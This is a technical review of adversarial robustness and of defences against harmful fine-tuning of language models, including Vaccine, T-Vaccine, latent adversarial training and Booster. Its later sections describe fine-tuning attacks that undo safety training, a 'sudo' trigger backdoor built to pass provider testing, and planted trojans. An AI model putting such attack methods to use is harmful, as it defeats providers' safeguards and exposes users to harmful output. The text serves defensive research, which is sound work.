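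- SAM, for small ε: W ≈ (1 + ⅔ε²) times the value under standard training

For SAM, ε bounds a change to w₁ alone, because the model's other weights are fixed. With p = 0.9, n = 100 and η = 0.1, standard training gives W = 2.197/20 ≈ 0.110. Adversarial training with ε = 0.05 doubles this to 0.220. For SAM with ε = 0.3, the published formula gives W ≈ 0.116.

In this example, doubling W lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs from 93.0% to 91.1% but raises accuracy under an attack of size 0.05 from 87.8% to 90.1%, close to the 90% that the robust feature would achieve alone.

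The figure for SAM is too high because of an error in the proof. The slope of the accuracy with respect to w₁ contains the factor exp(−w₁²/2n), which becomes exp(−w₁²) partway through. With the correct factor, the relative increase is ε²/(3n) instead of ⅔ε², and W rises only from 0.10986 to 0.10989.

SAM still increases W, but only by a tiny amount. It chooses w₁ so that accuracy is equal at w₁ − ε and w₁ + ε. Accuracy falls slightly more slowly above the best value than below it, so the chosen w₁ is slightly above the best value. To match adversarial training in the example, ε would have to be about 1.2 under the published formula but about 17 under the corrected one. An ε of 17 is larger than w₁ itself, which is about 11, and far outside the range where the approximation holds. The model therefore supports the direction of the effect but cannot explain gains as large as those in the experiments.

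### Tests on images and text

Zhang and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18, the 18-layer network from the AWP experiments, and attacked it with AutoAttack. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is ordinary training on batches. One of the two versions of adversarial training limits the change to each color value, and the other limits the length of the whole change.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) |
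|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4 | 43.6 | 77.7 | 19.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial training, each value within 8/255 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| Adversarial training, length within 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

On CIFAR-10, SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised robust accuracy by 20 points without lowering clean accuracy. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy far more but lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Adding AWP to the first version of adversarial training raised robust accuracy slightly, to 80.1%, and lowered clean accuracy to 82.0%.

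The attack in these tests was very weak, able to change an image by an L2 distance of at most 32/255. The usual benchmark lets an attacker change each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 color values by 8/255, which allows an L2 distance about 14 times as large. Spread evenly, the weaker attack changes each value by about 0.6/255. Even so, it made ordinarily trained models misclassify most images.

SAM's advantage shrinks quickly as the attack grows. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), an earlier version of the work, doubled the change allowed per color value from 1/255 to 2/255. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 28.3% to 6.5% with SAM and from 13.6% to 1.7% with standard training. With adversarial training at 8/255, it fell only from 55.1% to 50.4%. SAM alone would probably give almost no protection against attacks at the usual 8/255.

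For such small attacks, mild adversarial training is a fairer comparison than the standard kind. When Zhang and colleagues limited the training attack on CIFAR-100 to a length of 16/255, the network reached 57.9% robust accuracy and 74.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 46.5 points higher than SGD's, and its clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower. SAM at its best setting for robustness, ρ = 0.5, reached 30.1% robust accuracy and 77.8% clean accuracy. SAM is the better choice only if any loss of clean accuracy is unacceptable, or if the roughly tenfold increase in computation from adversarial training is too much.

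The size of the gain is also uncertain. Two of the paper's tables report different figures for SAM with ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 47.8% and 57.8%, but the same clean accuracy. The lower figure is probably right because it fits better with the neighboring settings. Architecture matters more. With ρ = 0.1, SAM gained 11.9 points on the network in the table, but only 2.4 on a WideResNet and 2.9 on a vision transformer. SAM also did not help against ordinary image corruptions such as fog, blur and noise, where its average accuracy was 32.6% with ρ = 0.3, compared with 34.9% for SGD.

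At ρ = 0.5, adaptive SAM gave less robustness than plain SAM (44.2% compared with 58.4%), but the same ρ doesn't allow the same weight change in both methods. Adaptive SAM bounds the change relative to the size of the weights, while plain SAM uses an absolute bound. Most weights are much smaller than 1, so a relative bound of 0.5 allows a much smaller change than an absolute bound of 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They ran two attacks that try to reverse the classification by changing words. SAM reduced the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of the other from 84.1% to 74.5%. Accuracy on the original reviews was 84.6% with SAM and 84.4% with standard training.

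Adversarial training was not clearly better than SAM. Training on examples from the first attack reduced that attack's success to 16.9%, but the other attack then succeeded 86.8% of the time. SAM's gain was more even across the two attacks, though the stronger one still succeeded about three times in four. This version of adversarial training added ready-made adversarial examples to the training data, which is weaker than attacking the current network at every step.

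### Flatness and confidence

SAM flattens the loss on clean examples, whereas Stutz and colleagues found a strong correlation between robustness and flatness of the loss on attacked images. A link between robustness to changed weights and robustness to changed inputs is still plausible. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues that training on modified copies of the data flattens the loss with respect to the input, and that this corresponds to flatness with respect to the weights. Stutz and colleagues also found that image augmentation made networks much flatter, which is consistent with this argument.

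Walter and colleagues identified a problem with inferring robustness from flatness. They derived a formula for relative sharpness, a measure that multiplies the curvature of the last layer by the size of its weights. For a single example, it is

‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × Σ qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)

where W is the last layer's weight matrix, h the embedding it receives, and qⱼ the probability the network gives to class j. The correct label does not appear. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure, whether it is right or wrong.

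During a ten-step attack on an image, with the usual bound of 8/255, the measured sharpness rose to a peak as the image approached the decision boundary, where the network is least certain. It then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong label, while the loss kept rising. This explains why adversarial examples were found in flat regions.

A network can also become flatter without becoming any more robust. Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, with no retraining. If the scores of two classes differ by 2, the network is 88% confident. Multiplying the weights by 10 increases the difference to 20, and the sum in the formula falls from 0.21 to about 0.000000004. This decrease far outweighs the hundredfold increase in ‖W‖², so the network becomes flatter. But the class with the highest score stays the same for every input,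 so the same altered images fool both networks.

In their experiments, larger factors kept the loss low for longer along an attack's path before it rose abruptly. Flatness at the original image predicted how far the loss stayed low, but this distance was too short to prevent misclassification. The flat stretch can also lead a tester to overestimate robustness, since gradient-based attacks have little slope to follow there.

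Adaptive sharpness has the same weakness. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that if a classifier already gets every training example right, scaling up its class scores keeps lowering its adaptive sharpness. They therefore also measured sharpness after normalizing the scores, but still found no useful correlation with test error.

Opazo, replying to Walter and colleagues in 2026, pointed out another way to change relative sharpness without changing the network's behavior. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. Statisticians often use this freedom to set one class's weights to zero. Doing this for each class in turn gave, on average, twice the relative sharpness measured with weights centered on zero. The shift doesn't affect plain SAM, because it changes neither the gradient nor the allowed length of the perturbation.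 It does affect adaptive SAM, which allows larger changes to larger weights so that rescaling them makes no difference.

The more serious problem was the robustness guarantee that Walter and colleagues derived from flatness, which omitted the slope of the loss for single examples. Opazo's repaired bound restores it. If an embedding moves by d, then

rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖‖d‖ + D²‖d‖²/8

where g is the gradient for that example and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the earlier example with three identical inputs, g has length 0.231 and D is 0.693 for the two labeled 1. For either of these two, the repaired bound limits the rise from a shift of 0.01 to 0.002317, and the actual rise is 0.002316. If one tolerates a rise of at most 0.0001, the original guarantee declares every shift up to 0.03 safe. The repaired one allows only 0.0004.

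The repaired bound is tight only for very small shifts. In five trained CIFAR-10 networks, its median was 1.04 times the actual rise when the embedding moved by 0.001% of its length, but 38 times when it moved by 1%. The bound covers only changes to the last embedding, so a guarantee for altered images would also require a limit on how much the earlier layers can magnify a change.

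## Vaccine: perturbing hidden embeddings during safety training

Huang and colleagues also looked in the hidden embeddings for the reason that fine-tuning undoes a language model's safety. They fine-tuned the SFT-aligned Llama2-7B on user data with growing shares of harmful examples, then ran the original alignment prompts through it again. At every attention layer, they compared the output before and after the user's fine-tuning. The length of the difference, which they call embedding drift, grew with the share of harmful data, as did the alignment loss and the harmful score. They named this pattern harmful embedding drift and designed Vaccine to make models tolerate it.

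### Does drift cause the loss of safety?

The Vaccine paper identifies drift as the cause of broken alignment in its list of contributions, but only conjectures this in its analysis. The evidence is a correlation. During one attack, drift began to climb at around step 1,000 and the alignment loss at around step 1,500. That order fits the claim that drift breaks alignment, but changes to the weights produce both. Harmless training also changes the weights, so it causes drift too.

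The paper contains another reason for doubt. A Llama2-7B model with no safety training drifted less than the aligned one, but its harmful score rose much more, from 34.2% after clean fine-tuning to 81.0% with 5% harmful data.

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested the causal claim more directly in *Safety Anchor*. They fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples while penalizing the distance between its representations and the safe model's across all layers. Between steps 120 and 480, drift stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12% to 59%. Fine-tuning on a harmless task without the penalty caused more drift. The amount of drift therefore does not determine whether a model is safe.

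Where the drift occurs matters more. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues penalized changes in a single layer's response to a few harmful prompts while the model trained on data that was 10% harmful. The harmful score was 76.8% with the penalty on layer 2, 55.9% on layer 30 and 5.8% on layer 32, the last layer. When they held an earlier layer in place, later layers could still learn to produce harmful answers. A stronger penalty might also have preserved safety in the first experiment, which used a weight of 0.5. The last-layer method needed a weight of about 10 to work well, although the two penalties are not on the same scale.

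The last-layer method requires the provider to modify every user's fine-tuning run, whereas Vaccine changes only the alignment stage.

### Training with shifted embeddings

Vaccine trains the model to keep giving safe answers while something shifts its embeddings:

minimize over w ( max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of the average over alignment examples of L(w, ε, x, y) )

The perturbation ε has one part for each layer, ε₁ to ε_L. Layer l receives the perturbed output of the previous layer, computes its own output and adds ε_l.

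To find the worst case, Huang and colleagues approximate the loss as its current value plus ε₁·g₁ + … + ε_L·g_L, where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's output. The argument for the worst-case step then applies to all the layers joined into one long vector:

ε_l = ρg_l / √( ‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_L‖² )

The layers share one perturbation budget, ρ, and those with larger gradients get more of it. If the 32 layers of Llama2-7B had equally large gradients, a ρ of 2 would shift each layer's output by 2/√32, or about 0.35. The approximation computes every gradient on the unperturbed network, so it ignores how a shift in an early layer changes the effect of a shift in a later layer.

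Each training step runs the model twice on the same batch of harmful prompts with safe answers:

1. Run the batch normally and compute the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to each attention layer's output.
2. Calculate ε₁ to ε_L from these gradients.
3. Run the batch again, adding ε_l to the output of layer l.
4. Compute the gradient of this second loss with respect to the weights and update them with it.

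Like SAM, Vaccine computes two gradients per step, but it doesn't change the weights until the update at the end of the step. The objective is written with a single ε for the whole dataset, but the procedure takes gradients with respect to the embeddings of the current batch. Each example has its own embeddings, so it gets its own shift.

The second pass nearly doubles the training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step for Llama2-7B on an A100 GPU. Memory use rises only from 38.45 to 38.57 GB.

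### What Vaccine gained

Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B on 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails, for 50 epochs. They trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the attention layers and merged it into the model. The simulated user then trained a new LoRA adapter for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, a mixture of sentiment classification and harmful data.

| Harmful share of user data | Harmful score, SFT (%) | Harmful score, Vaccine (%) | Fine-tune accuracy, SFT (%) | Fine-tune accuracy, Vaccine (%) |
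|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 42.4 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| 1% | 49.8 | 42.2 | 94.4 | 92.6 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 94.2 | 95.0 |

Vaccine had the lower harmful score in every row, by 3.4 to 9.8 points. With 500 test prompts, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points from sampling alone, so the gain is a little over two standard errors at a 10% harmful share and about one at 20%. Vaccine lowered fine-tune accuracy by less than two points, and not at all at the highest harmful share.

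Vaccine's harmful score was 6.2 points lower than SFT's after clean fine-tuning and 7.0 points lower with 10% harmful data, so most of its advantage at 10% was present without an attack. Compared with clean fine-tuning, 5% harmful data raised the harmful score by 4.0 points under SFT and 0.4 under Vaccine, which suggests that Vaccine resisted the attack at that level. With 10% harmful data, the increases were 6.6 points under SFT and 5.8 under Vaccine. With 20%, the score rose more under Vaccine than under SFT, by 14.2 points compared with 11.4.

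Like SFT, Vaccine aligned the model only weakly. Llama2-7B answered 72.6% of harmful prompts harmfully before any training and 43.8% after Vaccine alignment. The attack with 10% harmful data then raised this by 4.4 percentage points. A provider would be unlikely to release a model this harmful even before the attack, so these results are weak evidence of how Vaccine would protect a well-aligned model.

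A low harmful score can also be misleading. The unaligned model scored only 34.2% after clean fine-tuning, lower than both aligned models, because it had learned to give one-word answers. When asked how to make counterfeit money, it replied "counterfeit", which the judge marked as harmless. Adding some harmful examples to its training data taught it to write complete answers again, and its score more than doubled.

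How much Vaccine reduced the harmful score also depended on the user's task. The score fell from 52.6% to 41.6% with news classification and from 67.8% to 54.0% with general instructions, but only from 68.4% to 65.0% with math word problems, which needed more data and longer training. Vaccine also protected less well as the amount of user data grew. With the share of harmful examples held at 5%, raising the total number of examples from 500 to 2,500 increased the harmful score from 41.4% to 55.4% for Vaccine and from 49.6% to 61.4% for SFT.

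### Perturbation strength and random noise

Huang and colleagues varied ρ while keeping the attack at 10% harmful data:

| ρ | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0 |

Up to ρ = 1, Vaccine did about as well as SFT. Beyond that, a larger ρ lowered both the harmful score and accuracy on the user's task. Raising ρ from 5 to 10 reduced the harmful score by 2 points and accuracy by 3.8 points. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also mentions a trade-off between safety and performance in some settings.

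Random noise gave a much worse trade-off between harmfulness and accuracy than Vaccine. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.005, the harmful score was 56.0% and the accuracy 73.8%. Vaccine's harmful score at ρ = 2 was 7 points lower and its accuracy 19.8 points higher. (The paper's text gives ρ as 0.2 here, but its table lists these figures under ρ = 2.) Noise of variance 1 lowered the harmful score to 16.6%, but accuracy fell to 46.6%, no better than guessing between positive and negative, so the model was probably too damaged to give harmful answers.

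The comparison does not control for the size of the perturbations, because ρ limits the length of Vaccine's whole perturbation while the noise variance applies to each entry. If the noise was added to the embeddings, which have 4,096 entries each, a variance of 0.005 would shift each embedding by about 4.5, far more than Vaccine does at ρ = 2. Random noise did more damage to the user's task and protected less, as expected if most of it pointed in directions that hardly affect the alignment loss.

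### T-Vaccine: perturbing selected layers

In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether all the layers need perturbing. They perturbed the first N layers of Llama2-7B and varied N. The harmful score after an attack was 14.6% with about 20 layers perturbed and 23.75% with all 32, so perturbing the last layers apparently made the defense worse.

Their method, T-Vaccine, chooses layers by how strongly they affect the harmful loss. It needs 200 examples of harmful prompts with harmful answers, which Vaccine does not. Every 200 training steps, it computes the length s_l of the harmful loss's gradient at each layer's output. Layer l then has the sampling probability

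p_l = s_l / (s₁ + … + s_L)

At each step, T-Vaccine draws eight layers with these probabilities and freezes the others. It perturbs and updates only those eight, again with two passes over the alignment data. The last ten layers are rarely chosen because their gradients on harmful data are small.

Frozen layers need no stored activations or gradients for their own updates. This reduced peak memory from 34.25 GB for Vaccine to 23.45 GB, so a 7-billion-parameter model can be aligned on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB.

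Liu and colleagues used a better alignment dataset, and their SFT model scored only 1% after clean fine-tuning, compared with 48.6% in the Vaccine paper. Their experiments are therefore also a better test of Vaccine itself:

| Harmful share of user data | SFT, harmful score (%) | Vaccine, harmful score (%) | T-Vaccine, harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 14.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
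| 10% | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 79.2 | 59.9 | 48.3 |

All three models started out safe here, so the differences come from the attack. With 20% harmful data, Vaccine's gain grew to 26 points, whereas the original experiments found almost no gain at that share. T-Vaccine gained another 15 points but still answered three in ten harmful prompts harmfully. With 10% harmful data, fine-tune accuracy was 95.0% for SFT, 92.0% for Vaccine and 92.4% for T-Vaccine.

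The gains varied with the model. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, SFT scored 68.3% at a harmful share of 10%, Vaccine 34.1% and T-Vaccine 25.6%. On Qwen2-7B, all three scored between 2.4% and 2.7%, so the attack had little effect even without Vaccine or T-Vaccine.

T-Vaccine's safety improvement over Vaccine probably comes mainly from leaving the last layers unperturbed. Concentrating the perturbation in fewer layers doesn't seem to explain it. If every layer's gradient has the same norm, a ρ of 1 over eight layers shifts each layer by 1/√8, or 0.35, the same as Vaccine's ρ of 2 over 32 layers. T-Vaccine's harmful score was 14.8% with a ρ of 1 and 15.0% with its default ρ of 3. Choosing layers by gradient may not have lowered the score either, since perturbing the first 20 layers worked equally well (14.6%). The main benefit of sampling layers is lower memory use.

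Small differences between these scores mean little. Raising ρ from 4 to 5 lowered T-Vaccine's harmful score from 19.8% to 10.6%, and raising it to 6 brought the score back to 16.6%. Estimating the layers' importance from 300 harmful examples gave 18.8%, but 100 gave 14.0% and 400 gave 15.2%. Nothing in the method explains such jumps, so they probably come from variation between runs.

### Vaccine on newer models

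Lu and colleagues tested Vaccine on newer models as a baseline for their own defense, using its published settings. With 10% harmful data, it lowered the harmful score of Llama3.1-8B from 67.8% to 61.4% and that of Gemma1.1-7B from 71.2% to 65.7%. These reductions of about 6 points are close to those originally reported and far smaller than the best results of Liu and colleagues.

They also report 61.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but that figure is doubtful. Three of Vaccine's four harmful scores on Qwen are identical to those on Llama, and the average printed for Qwen is Llama's average, which suggests a copying error.

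Vaccine gave no protection against a stealthier attack on Llama3.1-8B. Lu and colleagues added the word "sudo" to half of the harmful prompts in the user's data and paired these with harmful answers, while pairing the other half with refusals. The resulting models refused almost all harmful prompts without "sudo", so a provider who tested only those would not have noticed the attack. When "sudo" followed the prompt, the harmful score was 65.7% with SFT and 67.2% with Vaccine.

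All these attacks trained LoRA additions, so they don't show how well Vaccine works when an attacker trains all the weights. Later work has mostly used Vaccine as a baseline or a component. For example, in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined it with Booster, a defense that simulates harmful training steps. The combination produced the least harmful content of the methods they compared, though they used only ten prompts.

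### Latent adversarial training

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same mathematics for a different purpose, to help models withstand attacks and hidden flaws that developers have not found. One example is a trojan, a behavior planted through the training data that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Ordinary adversarial training needs inputs that cause the failure, and developers don't have those for an unknown trojan. Shifting the embeddings might set off the same internal process without the trigger.

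Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits the network at one layer. The first part f turns an input into an embedding, and the second part g turns the embedding into an answer:

minimize over w the sum over examples of ( max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) )

Huang and colleagues describe latent adversarial training (LAT) as the same optimization problem as their own. But unlike Vaccine, which perturbs every layer and finds the worst shift with one gradient step, LAT perturbs one layer, bounds the shift separately for each example, and takes many small steps. Casper and colleagues also state explicitly that they are not defending against an attacker who can reach the model's internals. Harmful fine-tuning reaches them by changing the weights.

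Their text experiments nevertheless resemble a repair after harmful fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable answers and planted eight trojans, each a keyword that triggered a nonsense string. They then trained the model on desirable answers alone while perturbing layer 4 of 32. On BeaverTails, LAT balanced forgetting harmful text and keeping harmless text better than adversarial training on the word embeddings, the model's first layer. On a second dataset, the two methods did about equally well.

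The trojan results were mixed. LAT removed trojans better on the second dataset and worse on BeaverTails, although the trojans were the same. In some configurations, LAT, ordinary adversarial training and random noise all made a trojan more entrenched. Results were clearer for images, where LAT improved the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and robustness to 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than adversarial training on the input. It also beat random perturbations of the same size.

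LAT was sensitive to the choice of layer, and Casper and colleagues found no principled way to set the size of the perturbation. They chose perturbations only to raise the loss. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version, targeted LAT, which directs the perturbation toward particular harmful behaviors.

### Separate shifts and shared weight changes

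A separate shift for each example suits LAT because the failures it targets come from individual inputs. In harmful fine-tuning, a single weight change moves the embeddings of all prompts together, and only a large change can move the embeddings of similar prompts in different directions.

Suppose two harmful prompts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28). A weight change of size 1.01 is enough to shift both outputs by one unit in the same direction, but shifting them by one unit in opposite directions requires a change of size 7.07. Vaccine's bound treats the two cases the same, because the combined length of the two shifts is √2 in both. Vaccine can therefore use its perturbation budget on combinations of shifts that are hard to produce by fine-tuning.

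An attacker may need only a simple shift in the embeddings. Lu and colleagues found that harmful prompts lie close together in the last layer of Llama3.1-8B. Their average squared distance from a question about making a bomb was 2.5, compared with 6.8 for film reviews. In another experiment, they restricted the attack to weight changes of the form BAᵀ, with a frozen random vector A and a trained vector B. Such a change moves a layer's output by B(Aᵀx), so the outputs for all inputs shift along the same line. All eight attempts, each with a different A, restored harmful behavior, with harmful scores above 65%.

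In principle, a defense against every separate shift also covers shared ones. But Vaccine trains on only one approximate worst case at a time, for 2,000 alignment examples, and its shifts are small. In the drift experiment by Lu and colleagues, embeddings moved by about 35 per layer even with the penalty, roughly a hundred times the 0.35 that Vaccine allows at ρ = 2. The two figures come from different models and different points in the network, so the ratio is only rough.

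Vaccine also perturbs embeddings to raise the alignment loss, whereas the attacker trains to lower the harmful loss. Keeping the alignment loss low during the attack does not ensure that the harmful loss stays high. When Huang and colleagues raised ρ from 0.1 to 1, the alignment loss at the end of the attack fell from 0.0300 to 0.0075, but the harmful score fell only from 56.8% to 54.4%. Raising ρ from 1 to 10 lowered the harmful score by another 10.2 points, while the alignment loss rose slightly, to 0.0089.

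## Booster and Antibody: making harmful training steps less effective

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty during the alignment stage to make a step of harmful training lower the harmful loss as little as possible, whereas Vaccine protects the alignment loss. *Antibody* (2026) uses almost the same penalty as *Booster* and adds a second defense during the user's fine-tuning run.

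Huang and colleagues call one training step on harmful data a harmful perturbation. To measure its effect, they fine-tuned a safety-aligned Llama2-7B in two separate runs, one using only harmful data and the other only sentiment classification data. Training on harmful data sharply lowered the harmful loss, even on unseen harmful examples, and raised the harmful score. Training on sentiment data slightly raised the harmful loss and left the harmful score almost unchanged. This suggests that a defense can weaken harmful steps without blocking the user's task.

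### The penalty on harmful progress

Booster minimizes

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − αg/‖g‖) ]

where f is the alignment loss, h is the harmful loss and g is the gradient of h at w. The expression in brackets is the drop in harmful loss from a simulated harmful step of length α, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The defaults are α = 0.1 and λ = 5. Each training step needs three gradients:

1. Compute ∇f(w) on a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers.
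2. Compute g on a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers.
3. Take the simulated step to w − αg/‖g‖ and compute the harmful gradient there, g′, on the same harmful batch.
4. Return to w and update it: w ← w − η[∇f(w) + λ(g − g′)].

A Taylor expansion shows what the penalty measures. Let u = g/‖g‖ be the direction of the harmful gradient and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the harmful loss. Then

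h(w) − h(w − αu) = α‖g‖ − ½α²uᵀHu + terms of order α³

For small α, Booster approximately penalizes the length of the harmful gradient. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* uses the same first-order approximation to motivate part of BECON.

The update in step 4 is not the exact gradient of the penalty. The direction u changes when w changes, so the chain rule multiplies g′ by a factor that contains H, which takes too much computation for a language model. Huang and colleagues simply treat this factor as 1. The exact gradient would be

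g − g′ + (α/‖g‖) H(I − uuᵀ)g′

The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the component of a vector along u. It removes g completely, so applying it to g′ leaves only the projection of g′ − g, which is about −α(I − uuᵀ)Hu. The omitted term is then about −(α²/‖g‖)H(I − uuᵀ)Hu, which is second order in α. The term Booster keeps, g − g′, is about αHu, the gradient of α‖g‖. Dropping the extra factor therefore doesn't change the gradient at first order in α.

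If the harmful loss is ½(4w₁² + w₂²) and α = 0.1, then at (1, 1) Booster keeps the gradient (0.388, 0.024) and omits the term (−0.0017, 0.0017), which is 0.6% as long. But the omitted term has ‖g‖, the length of the harmful gradient, in its denominator. At (0.01, 0.01), where the harmful gradient is 1/100 as long, the omitted term is 60% as long as the one Booster keeps. The approximation is therefore least accurate where Booster has succeeded in making the harmful gradient small.

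### How this differs from SAM

SAM also penalizes the length of a gradient, but it is the gradient of the loss that training minimizes. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, added a penalty μ‖∇L‖ to an ordinary loss L and approximated its gradient from two points, w and a point a distance r uphill. The combined gradient is

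(1 − μ/r) ∇L(w) + (μ/r) ∇L(w + r∇L/‖∇L‖)

Setting μ = r gives SAM. Choosing μ and r separately usually worked slightly better. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet had an error rate of 19.0% with standard training, 16.5% with SAM and 16.0% with separately chosen values.

SAM minimizes both a loss L and the size of its gradient, and these goals are compatible because the gradient is zero at a minimum of L. Booster's goals can conflict. Safety training normally raises the harmful loss, but Booster's penalty only requires a small harmful gradient, which can occur where the harmful loss is at a minimum as well as where it is high and flat. The penalty moves the weights along −Hu, where H is the Hessian of the harmful loss and u is the unit vector along its gradient g. This changes the harmful loss in proportion to −‖g‖uᵀHu, so the penalty lowers the harmful loss wherever that loss curves upward along its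 gradient.

This may explain an unexpected result. Harmful loss rose from 1.58 to 3.92 during SFT alignment but only to 1.74 during Booster alignment, although the alignment loss fell almost as far with Booster (to 0.019, compared with 0.013). Huang's slides on *Booster* (2025) describe this low starting point as a gap between the ideal case and the measured one. Yet when the models were fine-tuned with 10% harmful data, the SFT model's harmful loss dropped quickly and was well below Booster's after 2,000 steps. A high harmful loss before release is therefore a poor sign of how well a model will resist harmful fine-tuning.

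Huang and colleagues had first tried to directly raise the harmful loss after the simulated step. The loss grew without limit, and the model eventually answered every prompt by repeating a single word. Training stayed stable when they instead penalized how much the step lowered the harmful loss.

### What Booster gained

The main experiments aligned Llama2-7B using 5,000 alignment examples and 5,000 harmful ones, both from BeaverTails. The simulated user then fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs on a mix of sentiment classification and harmful data. Both stages used LoRA at rank 32, and the harmful score covers 1,000 test prompts. For comparison, Huang and colleagues tested Lisa, a defense that alternates between the user's data and safe examples during the user's fine-tuning.

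| User data | SFT, harmful score (%) | Vaccine (%) | Lisa (%) | Booster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, none harmful | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 examples, 5% harmful | 21.9 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 33.7 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 61.7 | 55.2 | 39.1 | 25.5 |
| 500 examples, 10% harmful | 13.6 | 4.5 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,500 examples, 10% harmful | 63.9 | 53.6 | 33.5 | 20.1 |
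| 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 75.3 | 73.8 | 51.5 | 50.9 |

Booster's lead over SFT at 10% harmful data is 25 points, far beyond sampling error. But the protection weakens with longer training. At a batch size of 10, increasing the user examples from 500 to 2,500 raises the number of training steps from 1,000 to 5,000, and Booster's harmful score rises from 3.8% to 50.9%. Booster makes each harmful step less effective, so an attack needs more steps to succeed, which is weak resistance in Rosati and colleagues' terms.

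Booster did not reduce accuracy on the user's task. With 10% harmful data, accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 93.1% for SFT. With clean data, it was 92.9%, compared with 81.5% for SFT. Huang and colleagues suspect that the SFT model had learned to refuse too readily and that the penalty prevented this.

Booster's effect varied with the task. On news classification, it lowered the harmful score from 30.7% to 7.1%, but on general instructions only from 40.7% to 36.7%. On math word problems, it is unclear whether Booster or Vaccine did better, because the scores are 6.4% for Booster and 3.7% for Vaccine in one of the paper's tables, but 9.5% and 10.5% in another for what appears to be the same setting. On sentiment classification, Booster also lowered the harmful score of two newer models, from 64.3% to 11.2% for Gemma2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2-7B.

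The extra gradients raised alignment time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours, somewhat more than threefold, and peak memory from 49.3 to 57.9 GB.

### Sensitivity to settings

Booster works only within a limited range of λ and α. With α = 0.1 and 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 26.0% for λ = 1, 8.3% for λ = 5 and 5.2% for λ = 20, but 23.4% for λ = 50 and 77.2% for λ = 100. A very large λ probably leaves the alignment loss with too little influence on training. With λ = 5, the score was 4.7% for α = 0.01 and 8.3% for α = 0.1, but 72.4% for α = 0.5.

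Huang and colleagues suggest that a step this long no longer resembles real harmful training. Such a long step can also make the penalty misleading. Suppose the harmful loss along its gradient is ½cx² and the model is at x = 0.04. A step of 0.1 overshoots the minimum and lands at −0.06, where the loss is 0.001c higher. The penalty is then negative, and training can lower it further by increasing the curvature c, even though an attacker who takes shorter steps would still reach the minimum.

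A rough estimate suggests that the steps in these attacks were shorter. Both stages used AdamW, whose early steps change each weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.00001. If the LoRA covered three attention matrices per layer, it had about 25 million weights, and an early step was about 0.05 long. This length is close to the values of α that worked and a tenth of the value that failed.

The defender also needs enough harmful examples. With 50, the harmful score was 5.1%, about as low as with 5,000 (4.0%). With 20, it was 54.0%, and with five it was 65.9%, both worse than SFT. One possible reason is that a model can shrink the harmful gradient on a few examples by memorizing their harmful answers.

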